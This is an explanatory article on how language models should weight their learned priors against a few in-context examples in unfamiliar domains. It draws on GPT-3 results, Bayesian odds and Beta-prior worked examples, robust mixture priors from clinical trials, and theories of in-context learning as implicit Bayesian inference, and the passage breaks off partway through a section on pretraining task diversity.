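# How language models should update on few in-context examples in unfamiliar domains

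## What does it mean for a language model to learn from examples in its prompt?

In-context learning means using examples in a language model's prompt to do a task without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An example is an input paired with its output, such as a sentence and its translation or a film review and a verdict on it. A model given a few such pairs and then a new input will usually produce an output of the same sort. This works best when the task resembles something the model saw often in training. How the model should use examples is less clear in an unfamiliar domain, where the labels, relations or structure were rare, absent or different in the training data. What the model learned from its vast training text may not apply there, and it can conflict with the few examples in the prompt, which may not be typical of the domain either.

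### Prediction, training and the prompt

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which developers first set in pretraining. They run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights to make each token that actually came next more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

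This procedure does not train a model to learn from examples, so the Stanford AI Lab calls the ability a mystery in an introduction to the subject. Its tentative explanation is that the ability comes from the coherence of documents. The rows of a table share a format, and a page of frequently asked questions alternates between question and answer, so a model that predicts such text well has to infer from the earlier lines what kind of document the text belongs to. A list of examples in a prompt also follows a consistent pattern.

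After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore usually add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on tasks phrased as requests and paired with good responses. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model with 137 billion weights, beat the larger GPT-3 in over 80% of evaluations that gave neither model any examples.

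The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to write. In zero-shot answering the prompt holds an instruction or a question and no examples. In few-shot answering it holds a few examples as well. Here is a complete few-shot prompt with two:

```
Review: The plot dragged and the jokes fell flat.
Label: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Label: positive

Review: I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
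Label:
```

The model's task is to supply the next word. The third review shares no word with the first two, so copying is not enough. Without the first two reviews, the prompt would be zero-shot and vague, since nothing would indicate what sort of label to give. OpenAI advises developers to try zero-shot first, then few-shot, and to fine-tune (change the weights by training on the task) only if neither works. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), zero-shot tends to fail with novel formats, labelling schemes specific to one field, and instructions that leave the requirements open.

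### What GPT-3 showed, and what it left open

In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3. Until then, the usual way to get a model to do a new task was to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples or more. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and tested them on more than two dozen datasets without updating their weights. They gave the models an instruction only, one example, or as many examples as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. GPT-3's few-shot scores are therefore a poor guide to what three or five examples can do.

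On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% in the few-shot condition. On WebQuestions, another factual question set, its score rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. Examples about other facts can hardly have taught the model the missing answers. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the expected style of answer, were unlike what GPT-3 had seen. If so, much of the 27-point gain came from knowledge that the model already had but did not use when given the question alone.

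Brown and colleagues also devised tasks that were unlikely to occur in any training text. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word after a random punctuation mark or space had been inserted between its letters. It scored 8.3% with no examples and 67.2% with a hundred. In another, the letters were rotated, so that "inevitably" became "lyinevitab", and the score rose from 3.7% to 37.9%. When it had to unscramble reversed words, GPT-3 scored below 1% with or without examples. The researchers took the gains as a sign that GPT-3 learned these tasks from the prompt, because it could hardly do them without examples. That inference is weaker than it looks, because GPT-3 also did badly on WebQuestions without examples, and there the more likely problem was that the prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer to give.

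They left open whether few-shot prompting teaches a model a new task from scratch or only helps it identify a task it learned in training, and they thought the answer probably varied by task. They thought the ability to translate must come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using made-up words seemed more like new learning. Researchers now distinguish task recognition, which is using examples to identify a task the model already knows, from task learning, which is using them to infer a new mapping. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) credits this distinction to Pan and colleagues (2023).

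Later theoretical work gives some support to the recognition view. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, assumed that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks and concluded that in-context learning is then more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, which puts the tasks in the training data from the start. *Learning without training* (2025) still treats whether the model really learns from the examples or is merely steered by them as one of the field's central questions.

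Examples do not always help. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without human-written worked solutions in the prompt. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% with no examples and at best 74.1% with them. A Qwen model fell from 88.6% to 83.4%. Both models had evidently already learned better ways of setting out a solution than the examples showed.

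### Prior, evidence and posterior

Suppose the model in the film review example has read only the last review and the word "Label". It might assign some probability to "positive", but also to "comedy" or a number of stars. In probability theory, these initial probabilities are called the prior. They come from the model's training and the wording of the prompt, before it has seen the examples. The examples are the evidence, and here they make star ratings and genres improbable, leaving a choice between two words. Combining the prior with the evidence gives updated probabilities, called the posterior. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, specifies how the two should be combined.

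Both examples in this prompt fit the rule "positive if the reviewer likes the film", but they fit the rule "positive if the review mentions the cast" equally well. Under the second rule, the third review is negative. The model answers "positive" because its prior favours the first rule. In the text it was trained on, people sort reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film and hardly ever by whether the review mentions the cast.

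The prior weight is the share of a prediction that comes from the prior rather than the examples, from 0 (only the examples count) to 1 (only the prior counts). The right value depends on the prompt, because domains can be unfamiliar in different ways.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

The mildest case is **a known task with new label names**. An example is the prompt above with "negative" replaced by "foo" and "positive" by "bar" throughout. These labels are arbitrary, in that they have no meaning for the task but the prompt applies them consistently. The model should still rely on what it learned in training about praise and complaint, but it should use the examples to determine which label goes with which sentiment. Five consistent examples are ample, since there are only two ways to assign the labels.

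The next case is **a known law with unknown constants**. Under Newton's law of cooling, an object loses heat at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature and that of its surroundings. A model that has read physics textbooks knows this law, but it can't know how fast a particular cup of coffee cools or how warm the room is. Suppose the five examples are readings of the coffee's temperature at regular intervals. Three exact readings would determine both unknowns, so the other two can help catch measurement errors. The model should use the examples to estimate the two constants and let them have almost no effect on the shape of the curve. If one reading is far off the curve, a measurement error is more likely than a failure of the law.

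In the third case, the prompt shows **a relation that contradicts what the model knows**. The Stanford AI Lab describes a task, devised by a researcher named Rong, in which the examples label sports as "animal" and vegetables as "sport". GPT-3 performed almost perfectly on it. The prior against each pairing is strong, but five such examples deserve a lot of weight because a careless labeller would not make the same mistake five times in a row. Flipped labels, such as "negative" for every positive review, also belong to this case. Five readings of hot coffee getting steadily hotter on a cold table contradict the model's knowledge as strongly, but they deserve less belief. The author of a prompt can decide what its labels mean but not how coffee behaves, so a broken instrument or a column pasted in backwards is the more probable explanation for the readings.

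The hardest case is **a structure absent from training**. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a model trained only on material for American children up to the fifth grade. It solved 34% of mathematics problems at that level without examples, and 6% of problems beyond it. None of the sets of examples that the researchers tried gave the model the harder skills, although some changed how it wrote its answers. Larger models face a similar difficulty in *CL-bench* (2026), a test that includes entirely fictional legal systems. Its prompts supply the new knowledge itself and not only examples, yet the best model at the time solved only 23.7% of the tasks. If a prompt contains five judgments from such a legal system and asks for a sixth, the model's knowledge of real law may be a poor guide, so the model should rely mostly on the judgments. But many different rules fit five judgments, so it should be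 far less sure of its answer than in the case of "foo" and "bar", where the examples also mattered a great deal.

Real prompts mix these cases. A laboratory may report a well-known reaction in private codes, with unpublished rate constants. A good answer then takes the rate law from training and the codes and constants from the examples, so the model should weight its prior heavily for the law and lightly for the codes and constants.

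### Two ways to go wrong

A model can rely on learned knowledge even when it does not apply. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a simple case that uses a stated fact instead of examples. The prompt states the city where a person with an invented name lives, and the model then has to name that city. A model fine-tuned to remember a different city for one such person assigned a probability of about 64% to the remembered city and 16% to the one in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the same model gave the city in the prompt with near certainty. For several other names, the fine-tuned model still answered from the prompt.

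There is reason to expect language models to treat new tasks as familiar ones to some extent. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that if developers train a model on a fixed set of tasks, the best policy during training is to treat every prompt as one of those tasks. A model that follows this policy will misread anything new. Ordinary pretraining text is far more varied than a fixed list of tasks, so the argument identifies a pressure on language models but doesn't show that they follow this policy.

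The opposite error is to overfit a few unrepresentative examples by treating their incidental features as the rule. If every positive review in a prompt is about a comedy, a model may label new reviews by genre rather than sentiment. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends three to five examples that vary enough to keep its Claude models from picking up unintended patterns.

Accurate examples can also mislead. Jang and colleagues asked a model for the consumer surplus, roughly what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, in a market with two competing firms. With no examples, it derived the formula from economic theory and got the right answer, 1,481.5. With ten correct examples in the prompt, it still worked out the quantity sold from theory, but it estimated the surplus by drawing a straight line between the two examples with the nearest quantities, which gave 1,544.8. This estimate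 was wrong because surplus also depends on the demand curve, and those two examples came from markets with different demand curves.

Giving the prior more weight would have helped in the market problem but hurt in the question about the invented person's city. A model given five surprising examples has to infer which of these situations it is in, often with little evidence besides the examples themselves.

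## How far should a few examples move a good reasoner?

Bayes' rule determines exactly how far a few examples should move a reasoner, but only if the reasoner can specify how probable each hypothesis was before the examples and how well each hypothesis predicts them. The arithmetic is then easy. Most mistakes come from the inputs, and the most common is probably relying on a prior that was sound in earlier domains but fails in the new one.

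### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews in which every glowing review has the label "negative" and every scathing one "positive". Either the labels have their usual meaning and the author has made mistakes, or the author has flipped them. A reasoner who starts out 95% sure of the usual meaning has prior odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an example is under one hypothesis than under the other. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

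posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose 90% of labels follow whichever convention the author is using. The label "negative" on a glowing review then has a probability of 0.1 under the usual meaning and 0.9 under the flipped one, so each such example divides the odds for the usual meaning by 9. The first lowers the odds from 19 to about 2.1, and the second lowers them to 0.23, which makes flipped labels 81% probable. After five, the reasoner should be 99.97% sure that the labels are flipped.

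If the labels are only 60% reliable, each contradiction divides the odds of the usual meaning by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After five contradictions, the usual meaning is still 71% probable. It remains slightly more likely than not after seven, and the eighth reverses the belief. So the same five examples can justify near-certainty that the usual meaning is wrong or only mild doubt about it, depending on how much the reasoner trusts the labels.

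The reasoner often doesn't know how reliable the examples are either. If 90% and 60% seem equally probable, it has to average the probability of the examples over both cases. Four contradictions then make the flip more probable than not, and five make it 77% probable. An example that agrees with the usual meaning is evidence against the flip. If the reliability is known, one agreement exactly cancels one contradiction, so four contradictions and one agreement count the same as three contradictions.

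In *Technical Introduction*, a primer on probabilistic inference, Griffiths and Yuille apply the same rule to two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Ten heads in a row favour the biased coin by 357 to 1, while five heads and five tails favour the fair one by 165 to 1. They also take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, so the prior and the data each contribute a separate amount to the total. Alan Turing used log likelihood ratios in this way to help decipher German naval codes in the Second World War.

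### Prior strength as imaginary observations

Many questions involve more than two hypotheses. For example, a reasoner may want to know how often a familiar rule gives the right output in a new domain, and the success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for such a rate. Beta(8,2) works as if the reasoner had already seen 8 successes and 2 failures, and it puts the chance of success next time at 8/10. To update, the reasoner adds the observed successes and failures to these counts.

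Beta(8,2) and Beta(80,20) both put the chance of success at 0.8, but the first stands for ten imaginary observations and the second for a hundred. If the rule then fails on five examples in a row, Beta(8,2) becomes Beta(8,7), and the predicted chance of success falls to 8/15, or 0.53. Beta(80,20) becomes Beta(80,25), and the prediction falls only to 80/105, or 0.76.

For a beta prior, the prior weight is the number of imaginary observations divided by the total number of imaginary and real ones. After five examples, it is 10/15, or 0.67, for Beta(8,2) and 100/105, or 0.95, for Beta(80,20). Griffiths and Yuille call the imaginary observations "virtual examples" and count them from a flat prior, Beta(1,1), under which every success rate is equally probable. By their count, Beta(8,2) has seven successes and one failure, but the predictions are the same. With a thousand virtual heads and a thousand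 virtual tails, ten real heads in a row raise the predicted chance of another from 0.5 to only 0.5025. With a flat prior, they raise it to 11/12, or 0.92.

A strong prior of this kind is right for an ordinary coin because coins are much alike. Eighty successes in a hundred earlier cases are good evidence about similar cases, but in an unfamiliar domain the reasoner may doubt that the new cases are similar at all, and a Beta(80,20) prior does not account for that doubt.

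### Doubt about whether the prior applies

The reasoner can express the doubt by splitting belief between two hypotheses. Suppose there is an even chance that the old record applies, giving a Beta(80,20) prior, or that it does not, giving the flat prior. To compare the hypotheses, the reasoner needs the probability of five straight failures under each. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood because it averages over all the success rates the hypothesis allows.

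Under the old record the first failure has a probability of 20/100. That failure counts as an observation, so the second has a probability of 21/101, and so on:

20/100 × 21/101 × 22/102 × 23/103 × 24/104 ≈ 0.00046

Under the flat prior the same failures are far less surprising:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

The ratio is about 360 to 1 against the old record. The probability that the record applies drops from 50% to 0.3%, and the predicted chance of success falls to about 14%, close to what the flat prior alone would give. The table shows the predicted chance of success after each failure.

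| Failures so far | Beta(8,2) | Beta(80,20) | Half Beta(80,20), half flat | Probability that the old record applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

The result doesn't depend much on the even split. A reasoner who begins 90% sure that the old record applies ends with an estimate of 0.16, and one who begins 99% sure ends with 0.28. Even a little initial doubt lets five failures outweigh a record of a hundred earlier cases.

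The doubt also has little effect on the prediction when the examples match the record. After five successes, the mixture puts the chance of another at 0.83, against 0.81 for Beta(80,20) alone. But those five successes raise the probability that the record applies from 50% to only 67%, because they are fairly probable under the flat prior too.

Clinical statisticians use this method when a new trial has few patients but older trials of the same treatment had many. In *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) proposed mixing a prior built from the old trials with a vague one. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* gives the version for yes-or-no outcomes. There, the vague prior is Beta(1,1), and its share of the mixture is the probability that old and new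 data conflict. There is no standard share; *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) uses 0.2, while *A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design* uses 0.5.

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, contrasts two ways to discount old data. Static discounting fixes the amount in advance. If each old observation counts as a tenth of a new one, 80 successes and 20 failures shrink to 8 and 2, which is how a reasoner might arrive at Beta(8,2). Dynamic discounting, which includes mixtures, relies on the old data less when the new data look different. The static method can't adjust in this way. As the table shows, Beta(8,2) still puts the chance of success above one half after five failures. The method would also have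 discounted the old record by nine-tenths even if every new example had agreed with it.

Earlier evidence often needs to be discounted when it is used in a prior. The FDA gives the example of a drug that already works in adults and is now being tested in children. If the prior gave the adult results full weight, they would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever those were.

A mixture can also mislead a reasoner if its vague part is too vague. Suppose old measurements put a compound's melting point at 100°C, give or take 1, and a new measurement with the same margin of error gives 104°C. The reasoner starts with a 50% probability that the old data apply, and otherwise uses a vague bell-shaped prior centred on 100. If that prior has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the new measurement lowers the probability that the old data apply to 12%. If the standard deviation is 1,000 degrees,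 the same measurement raises that probability to 93%, because the prior spreads its probability over absurd temperatures and leaves almost none near 104.

*Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) identifies this as a case of Lindley's paradox, and *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) concludes that statisticians should choose the vague part's spread and its share of the prior together. The problem is less severe for success rates than for temperatures, prices and reaction rates, because success rates can't go below 0 or above 1.

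### Checking for conflict

A reasoner can also check whether its prior conflicts with the data before deciding how to respond. *A limit result for the prior predictive* describes this conflict as arising where the likelihood is relatively high and the prior relatively low, meaning that the values that best explain the data are ones the reasoner had thought improbable. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, test for it by calculating how probable each possible result was under the prior, then adding up the probabilities of all results at least as improbable as the one that occurred. A very small total indicates that the prior and the data conflict.

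In their example, the prior is Beta(5,20), which has a mean success rate of one in five. One success in ten trials gives a total of 0.74, which is no cause for concern, whereas nine successes give 0.000117. For the five failures above, the same calculation gives 0.00046 under Beta(80,20) and 0.003 under Beta(8,2). Under a flat prior, the total is always 1 because every count of successes is equally likely.

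The check is also useful because the choice of prior matters most when the prior conflicts with the data. Nott, Wang and colleagues, in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, point out that we can expect conclusions to be robust to the prior only when there is no such conflict. After five successes, Beta(8,2) and Beta(80,20) give predictions of 0.87 and 0.81, which are the same for most purposes. After five failures, they give 0.53 and 0.76.

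A conflict between the prior and the data need not mean that the prior is wrong. Suppose that, before seeing the five readings of coffee getting hotter on a cold table, we put the chance that someone pasted the column in backwards at one in a hundred, and the chance that coffee heats itself at one in a billion. Both hypotheses predict rising readings about equally well, so the odds stay at about ten million to one in favor of the pasting error. Evans and Moshonov also accept that an investigator may find a conflict and keep the prior.

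### Learning how much domains differ

Past domains are also evidence about how much doubt a reasoner should bring to a new one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. A single black marble from a new bag then suggests that the whole bag is black, though it would reveal little if the person hadn't seen the earlier bags. The inference depends on a more general belief that each bag holds marbles of one colour, which Goodman called an overhypothesis.

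Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how ordinary Bayesian updating can produce such beliefs. Their model has a prior for each bag, but it learns the settings of that prior from all the bags together. One setting is the average mix of colours across the stack. The other is how strongly each bag tends to resemble that average, which corresponds to the number of imaginary observations, described above, that the learner should carry to the next bag. That number is large if past bags had similar mixtures and small if they differed sharply, in which case a single marble from the next bag greatly changes the learner's estimate of its mix.

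Kemp and colleagues tested their model on a task from a 1983 psychology study. Participants in that study imagined meeting one member of an unknown island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 other tribes, each uniform in skin colour, with obesity rates between 10% and 40%. After one member of a new tribe, the model put the share with brown skin at 99%, but it needed many more obese members before it predicted that most of the tribe were obese. A version that could not learn from the other tribes put both shares at 75%, because it had no basis for treating one person as better evidence about skin colour than about obesity.

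The same mechanism helps explain which kinds of experience best prepare a learner for new domains. Kemp and colleagues found that the best way to use 64 marbles to teach that bags are uniform is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags reveals those two bags in detail but little about bags in general. If only one marble is drawn from each of 64 bags, the learner never sees two from the same bag and so learns nothing about uniformity. Toddlers seem to learn in a similar way. In an experiment whose results the model reproduces, 17-month-olds learned invented names for four kinds of object from two objects of each kind, which matched only in shape. They then tended to extend a new name to objects of the same shape.

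A reasoner with wide experience is justified in holding some parts of a prior more firmly than others, because cooling rates and private codes have varied from case to case while the law of cooling has not. A language model's training text covers a vast range of domains, so it could in principle supply this knowledge. This is one attraction of theories that treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference.

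Hierarchical learning still assumes that the new domain belongs with the old ones. Kemp and colleagues note that the black and white bags fit both the overhypothesis that every bag is uniform in colour and the overhypothesis that every bag is all black or all white. If a green marble comes out of a new bag, a learner with the first overhypothesis expects more green marbles, while a learner with the second has no basis for predicting what comes next.

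### Hypotheses that the reasoner lacks

The lost learner gave green bags a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. A small nonzero prior avoids this problem. A reasoner who gives flipped labels one chance in a million needs only seven contradicting examples, each 90% reliable, to think them more probable than not. But this helps only with hypotheses that the reasoner can formulate. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, argues that updating explains how probability moves among hypotheses a learner already understands, but not how the learner came to understand them.

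The opposite policy, treating every possibility as equally probable, also fails. Six trials that can each succeed or fail have 64 possible sequences. If a reasoner gives all 64 the same probability and then sees five failures, two equally probable sequences remain, one ending in failure and one in success. The predicted chance of success is still 0.5, as it was before any trial. The flat prior gave a better prediction, 1/7, because it assumes that all the trials share one underlying success rate. More generally, "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over every possible way of assigning outputs to inputs, no learning method beats any other on inputs it has not seen. A reasoner can learn from five examples only if it already considers some patterns more probable than others.

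A more serious problem in practice arises when none of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Suppose the labels in the film prompt actually record whether a review is long or short, and length is unrelated to sentiment. If a reasoner considers only the usual and the flipped meaning, each will fit about half the examples, but one will usually fit more than the other by chance. In a hundred examples, a lead of ten is ordinary. If the reasoner assumes the labels are 90% reliable, that lead gives odds of 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favor of a false hypothesis.

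Five examples can be similarly misleading. If the labels have nothing to do with sentiment, there is still a 19% chance that at least four of the five contradict the usual meaning, which would make the reasoner at least 97% sure that the labels are flipped. Including unrelated labels as a third hypothesis gives a much better description of what five examples can establish. If the prior odds are 19 to 1 to 1 for usual, flipped and unrelated, then four contradictions and one agreement put the probability of flipped labels at 67% and of unrelated labels at 32%.

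Evans and Moshonov advise checking the model, meaning the set of possibilities it allows, before checking the prior. More data will eventually outweigh a bad prior, but only if the truth is among those possibilities, and more data can't add one that the model left out. With only a handful of examples, the two faults are hard to tell apart because either can make the data look surprising.

### How the examples came to be in the prompt

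So far each example has counted as a separate piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states that likelihoods for several observations multiply only if the observations are independent once the hypothesis is given. Labels from five people who each make occasional slips meet this condition. Five labels from one person who misread the instructions, or five coffee temperatures from one faulty thermometer, do not, because a single fault affects them all. If the five contradictions in the film prompt all trace back to one decision that was 90% reliable, they divide the odds of the usual meaning by 9 once, not five times. That meaning then remains 68% probable, compared with 0.03% if the labels were independent.

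Selection can weaken examples even more. Suppose a file holds a thousand reviews with their usual labels, about a hundred of which are wrong. Someone who picks five of those hundred for a prompt because they look interesting will produce contradictory examples whether or not the labels in the file were flipped. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the examples should not change the reader's belief about whether the labels were flipped. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the conditions of an observation as part of the evidence. The FDA asks drug companies to set criteria in advance for the old studies they will use, and to show that they did not choose studies because the results were favourable.

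Selection can also make examples stronger evidence. An author who wants to convey a rule will tend to choose clear cases and check the labels, so five examples written to teach deserve more trust than five rows from a messy spreadsheet. If the reasoner can't tell which kind a prompt contains, it should average over the possibilities, as with unknown reliability, and update less than it would if it knew the examples were written to teach.

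### Belief and action

A reasoner should weigh the consequences of error separately from updating on the examples. Wu notes that a decision model adds available actions, losses and a rule for choosing, which are not part of Bayes' theorem. Suppose the familiar rule in the mixture example classifies compounds as toxic or safe, and after its five failures it marks a new compound as toxic. The chance that this label is right is about 0.14, so the compound is probably safe. A chemist who believes this should still wear a respirator if exposure to a toxic compound would be more than about seven times as bad as the inconvenience of wearing one.

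People sometimes mix the two calculations. According to *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data*, the shares in a mixture prior should in principle express what the statistician believes, but in practice statisticians often choose them to limit how often a trial declares useless drugs effective. A regulator may have good reason to want that limit, but a share of 0.5 chosen this way is partly a policy about errors, and readers would be wrong to take it as an even chance that the old data apply.

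## Why might in-context learning amount to Bayesian inference?

The argument for a Bayesian reading of in-context learning is that a model must update on evidence to predict varied text well, even though developers do not program Bayes' rule into it.

Suppose a model trains on many lists of film reviews with labels that are 90% reliable, as before, and that 5 lists in 100 have flipped labels. Among the lists that open with a glowing review labelled "negative", 32% have flipped labels. If the second review in such a list is also glowing, it is labelled "negative" 36% of the time, so a model that predicts this label well gives "negative" a probability of 36%. A reasoner who starts 95% sure of the usual meaning, sees one contradiction and applies Bayes' rule arrives at the same probability. The model can learn to produce it by matching frequencies in its training text.

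Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove that if a family of tasks generates the training sequences, the predictor with the lowest possible average training loss weights each task's prediction by the probability of that task given the examples so far. A trained network may fall short of this predictor. The prior in the theorem is the mix of tasks in the training data, which may suit a new domain badly.

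### A hidden concept behind each document

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to explain why a list of examples works as a prompt. In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography". The text is produced by a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states, such as name, nationality and occupation, and emits a token at each one. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. In a biography, a name tends to lead to a nationality, and a nationality to an occupation.

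To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, and the same inference can pick out the task in a prompt. When the prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish". Xie and colleagues write the prediction as an integral:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

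The first factor is the prediction under one concept, and the second is the posterior probability of that concept given the prompt. The integral averages the predictions of all concepts, weighted by these probabilities. If the examples make one concept far more probable than the others, the average is close to that concept's prediction, and the model predicts as if the prompt had named the task.

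Prompts complicate this inference because they don't look like training documents. A biography that has just given Einstein's nationality goes on to his occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". That jump is unlikely under the biography concept and may be more likely under a wrong one. Each transition between examples can therefore count as evidence against the right concept.

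Xie and colleagues prove that in-context learning succeeds despite the joins between examples if the right concept is distinguishable, meaning that the evidence for it inside an example outweighs the most that a join could contribute in favour of any rival. Suppose the tokens inside an example typically favour the right concept by 8 to 1, and a join favours a rival by 4 to 1 at worst. Each example then doubles the odds, so starting from even odds, they reach 32 to 1 after five examples and about 1,000 to 1 after ten. If a join could favour the rival by 10 to 1, the guarantee would no longer hold. Longer examples help because they provide more tokens of evidence for each join. The inputs also provide evidence about what kind of document this might be.

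To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, using five concepts. They trained transformers, which underlie most current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Both became more accurate when prompts contained more examples and when the examples were longer. When the training documents all shared one concept, extra examples did not help. Training on random sequences also failed to produce in-context learning, even though those sequences included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

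In-context learning also failed on prompts built from five concepts that were absent from training. Bayes' rule implies this failure, since no number of examples can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. It is much harder to say which tasks lie outside the training range of a real language model.

In a version of GINC with 12 concepts and much more predictable text, zero-shot answering beat few-shot answering. Accuracy dropped with the first few examples but could recover as the prompt grew. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unnatural format distracted the model. This fits their theory, because an abrupt jump is less probable when the training text is more predictable.

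### Recognising a task and learning one

In GINC, the examples can only select one of a few fixed concepts. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) also models learning from the examples. Its training tasks are linear functions that fall into groups, each with its own typical inputs. In the simplest case, one group has slopes close to 1 and inputs centred on 1, while the other has slopes close to −1 and inputs centred on −1.

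An exact Bayesian predictor uses the examples to update the probability of each group and to shift its estimate of the slope within each group towards the examples. If the slopes within a group are very similar, a few examples mainly change the group probabilities. This is task recognition, which Lin and Lee call "task retrieval". With many examples, the estimates in all the groups move to the slope that the examples show, and the predictor has learned the task. The same calculation produces both task recognition and task learning, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

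The calculation also explains how examples can make a model worse before they make it better. Suppose that inputs within each of the two groups above have a standard deviation of 2, and that the prior on a group's slope carries as much weight as 20 examples. The prompt contains points with input 1 and output 0, so the true slope is 0, halfway between the two groups' slopes. An output of 0 is equally probable in both groups, but an input of 1 is 1.65 times as probable in the first group as in the second.

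Before seeing any examples, the predictor predicts an output of 0.24 for a new input of 1. After six examples, it assigns 97% probability to the first group and predicts 0.72. These six examples nearly triple the error, even though each update follows Bayes' rule exactly. After that, the shift within the group starts to outweigh the shift towards it. The prediction is back at 0.24 after 64 examples and keeps falling towards 0.

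GPT-3 had shown a similar pattern on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. It scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues attribute such dips to the format of the prompt, and Lin and Lee attribute them to recognition of the wrong task. The scores fit either explanation, but Lin and Lee's illustration supports theirs more directly. They gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the colour of bananas. The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow. It apparently treated the task as question answering, although the example showed translation.

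The theory also predicts how biased labels, which differ systematically from those of a familiar task, should affect a model. A few examples with such labels should help the model do the familiar task, because it can still recognize the task from them, but more should hurt, because the model starts to learn the bias. Lin and Lee tested this by giving GPT-4 examples of an altered form of addition and scoring its answers against both ordinary and altered addition.

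| Examples in the prompt | Error rate, ordinary addition | Error rate, altered addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

With two examples of an altered sum, GPT-4 still gave the ordinary sum about two-thirds of the time. By eight examples, it mostly gave the altered one. A prompt with about five examples falls in the middle of this change, where one more example can matter a great deal. Lin and Lee predict that random labels will also eventually do harm, and in their tests on several language models, the error began to rise once prompts were long enough.

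Their mathematics assumes linear tasks and noiseless labels, and neither assumption holds for language. The GPT-4 result supports the qualitative prediction, but the numbers in the table do not come from the theory.

### How training determines the prior

A model's training tasks are a finite sample of the tasks people might want it to do. Treating the sample as a complete list amounts to one prior, and using it to infer what tasks in general are like amounts to another.

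Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear functions of eight variables, with up to 16 noisy examples in each prompt. They varied the number of functions in the training data and compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. One has a prior that allows only the training functions. The other uses ridge regression, which fits a function to the examples while pulling its coefficients towards zero, and also works for new functions.

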